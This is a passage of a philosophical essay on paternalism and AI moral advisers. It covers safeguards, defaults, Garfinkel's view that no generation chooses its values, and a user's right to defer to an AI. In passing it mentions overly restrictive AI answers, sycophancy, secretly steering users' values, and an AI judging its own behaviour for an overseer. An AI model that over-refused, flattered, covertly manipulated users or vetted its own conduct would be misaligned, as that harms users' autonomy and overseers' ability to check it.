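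This justifies choosing defaults carefully, such as the first question Ruth's adviser asks, but it doesn't justify removing options. The manager has to put the cakes somewhere, but she doesn't have to stop selling them. Many defaults also work because people can't be bothered to change them, so they may improve what people do without improving how they think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default still influenced people's choices after they learned that it was there because it usually worked. So developers can probably disclose their defaults without making them ineffective, but disclosure may not make users think harder.

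### Sorting the safeguards

Dworkin thinks that a warning on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty. Bullock thinks unwanted information may interfere, since some smokers don't want to think about the future and some patients don't want to know their diagnosis. Dworkin's view is reasonable for a label, which a reader can ignore. Bullock's is reasonable for a reminder that interrupts every conversation, because the user can't ignore it.

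Restrictions on companies are harder to classify, because they limit one group to protect another. Dworkin argues that banning the manufacture of cigarettes is paternalistic if smokers know the risk and accept it, but that banning pollution is not, because the people who breathe the polluted air never agreed to it. Hidden manipulation resembles pollution in this respect, while persuasion that a user has knowingly requested resembles cigarettes.

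| Safeguard | Paternalistic? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing who paid for a message | No | People can ignore the information |
| Reminders that nobody can switch off | Mildly | Some users don't want them |
| Limits that users set for themselves | No, if they can cancel | They consented |
| Questions before a verdict, easy to skip | Hardly | Every option stays open |
| A compulsory pause before an irreversible choice | Yes, but softly if it only checks that the person understands | It delays people who have already decided |
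| One company's refusal to give moral verdicts | Slightly | Users can go elsewhere |
| A law that makes every company refuse | Yes, if its purpose is to protect users from themselves | Users have nowhere else to go |
| Secretly steering users towards better values | Yes | They can't consent to what they don't know about |
| A ban on hidden manipulation | No | Its targets never accepted the risk |
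| A ban on persuasion that users knowingly request | Yes | They accepted the risk |

A paternalistic safeguard can still be right. Dworkin argued, against Mill, that we can justify interfering with people for their own good in a significant range of cases. But Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, reports a practical argument that permitting paternalism tends to do more harm than good in the long run, because guardians who may interfere in good cases will also interfere in bad ones.

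Restrictions can also backfire. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) warns that overly restrictive answers lead users to leave or look for workarounds, but that simply complying neglects a duty of care. A model specification in *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on aligning AI systems with such documents, takes a middle course. The system should make risks clear and then respect the person's choice, unless she wants help with something genuinely harmful. This is a good default for most adults, but it is less suitable for children, for whom Mill also made an exception, and for people in an acute crisis, for whom Sharma and colleagues put immediate safety ahead of empowerment.

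### Has any generation chosen its values?

Perhaps there is nothing special to protect, because people have never controlled their future and so AI can't take that control away. Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) points out that nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that states would grow, slavery would become common and social hierarchies would harden. He thinks that as long as societies compete or drift at random, no generation really chooses the future.

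This is a good objection to the phrase "losing control of our future", but a weaker one to safeguards for reflection. Slavery was one of those unchosen changes, so the history hardly shows that such changes are harmless. People can also lose control of their own lives without losing control of history. Garfinkel gives the example of *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep people in a simulated world. Those people may have as much influence on the distant future as hunter-gatherers had, but they have far less control over their own lives. People's ability to notice a bad argument and change their minds is worth protecting even if they have no say over the distant future.

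Speed may make AI different. Farming spread over thousands of years, whereas developers can change a widely used system in a day. But slowness didn't give early farmers a choice either, since each generation mostly adapted to what it found. Speed matters mainly when a society has a way to correct its mistakes but the change happens too fast for it to work. Britain's campaign against the slave trade took decades, so a harmful shift that became entrenched within five years could leave too little time for a similar campaign. A post quoted in the discussion under Garfinkel's note denies that AI adds much to the problem, because human culture can already produce a very wide range of values, but it accepts that faster change could make matters worse for some people.

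The stronger difference is that control over AI is concentrated. Nobody directed the spread of farming, but a few companies decide how the most popular AI systems behave. Governments have had similar control over schools and newspapers, though rarely over something that talks privately with people in many countries. Concentrated control makes deliberate influence easier, but it also makes protection more practical, because users, courts and voters can put pressure on a company.

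Garfinkel also doubts that changes in values have driven most of history. He thinks new technology and economic growth came first and values often followed. As a partial counterexample, one participant said that vegetarianism has long been more common in India than in southern China, although the climate and crops are fairly similar. Garfinkel accepted that such cultural differences can matter and last, but thought technology mattered more over very long periods. If he is right, careful chatbots may do little to protect people's values while AI transforms the work and institutions around them.

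Another participant suggested that AI could be humanity's first and last chance to take control of its future. That would make today's choices more important, but it wouldn't show that people today should decide the values of the future. Garfinkel notes that missing the chance is bad only if people today would choose something better than what would happen anyway. Near-unanimous moral opinion has often been wrong, so it seems safer to preserve later generations' ability to change course than to choose for them.

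### The right to defer

Suppose a nurse has read about sycophancy and the persuasion experiments but still thinks her AI adviser judges moral questions better than she does. She wants its verdicts without Socratic questions. Many people may want something similar. Users gave high approval ratings to Claude conversations that risked distorting their views, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that these ratings might reflect a "robust human desire to defer".

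Mill's principle protects the nurse's choice to follow the adviser, and that choice may also be sensible. People let doctors and religious teachers guide them, and Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as a loss of power. Someone who uses satellite navigation, for example, hardly needs to know how to steer by the stars. If the adviser is right more often than the nurse, following it will improve her decisions.

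She has less reason to assume that it is. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Klingbeil and colleagues found in 2024 that people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who kept thinking about the reasoning. Moral skill also differs from navigation because she would need some of it to notice that her adviser had got worse. These are good reasons to warn her, but not to refuse her. The adviser could ask once a year whether she wants to continue, which would take her a minute and keep the arrangement from becoming permanent just because she never reconsidered it.

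She has a right to defer to the adviser, but she is still responsible for what she does. If the adviser tells her to lie to a dying patient and she does, the patient can blame her, just as the teacher's mother could blame her daughter. Some jobs also require people to use their own judgement. A juror who simply repeats an AI system's verdict has not done her job, and neither has an overseer who asks an AI system whether to approve its own behaviour.

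Deference can also harm society in a way that no single user causes. If 100 million people follow one adviser, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the adviser's opinion alone, and they all adopt its errors. Forcing them to think for themselves would be paternalistic and probably wouldn't work. Keeping several independently built advisers available would reduce the risk of shared errors while still letting people defer to whichever one they like.
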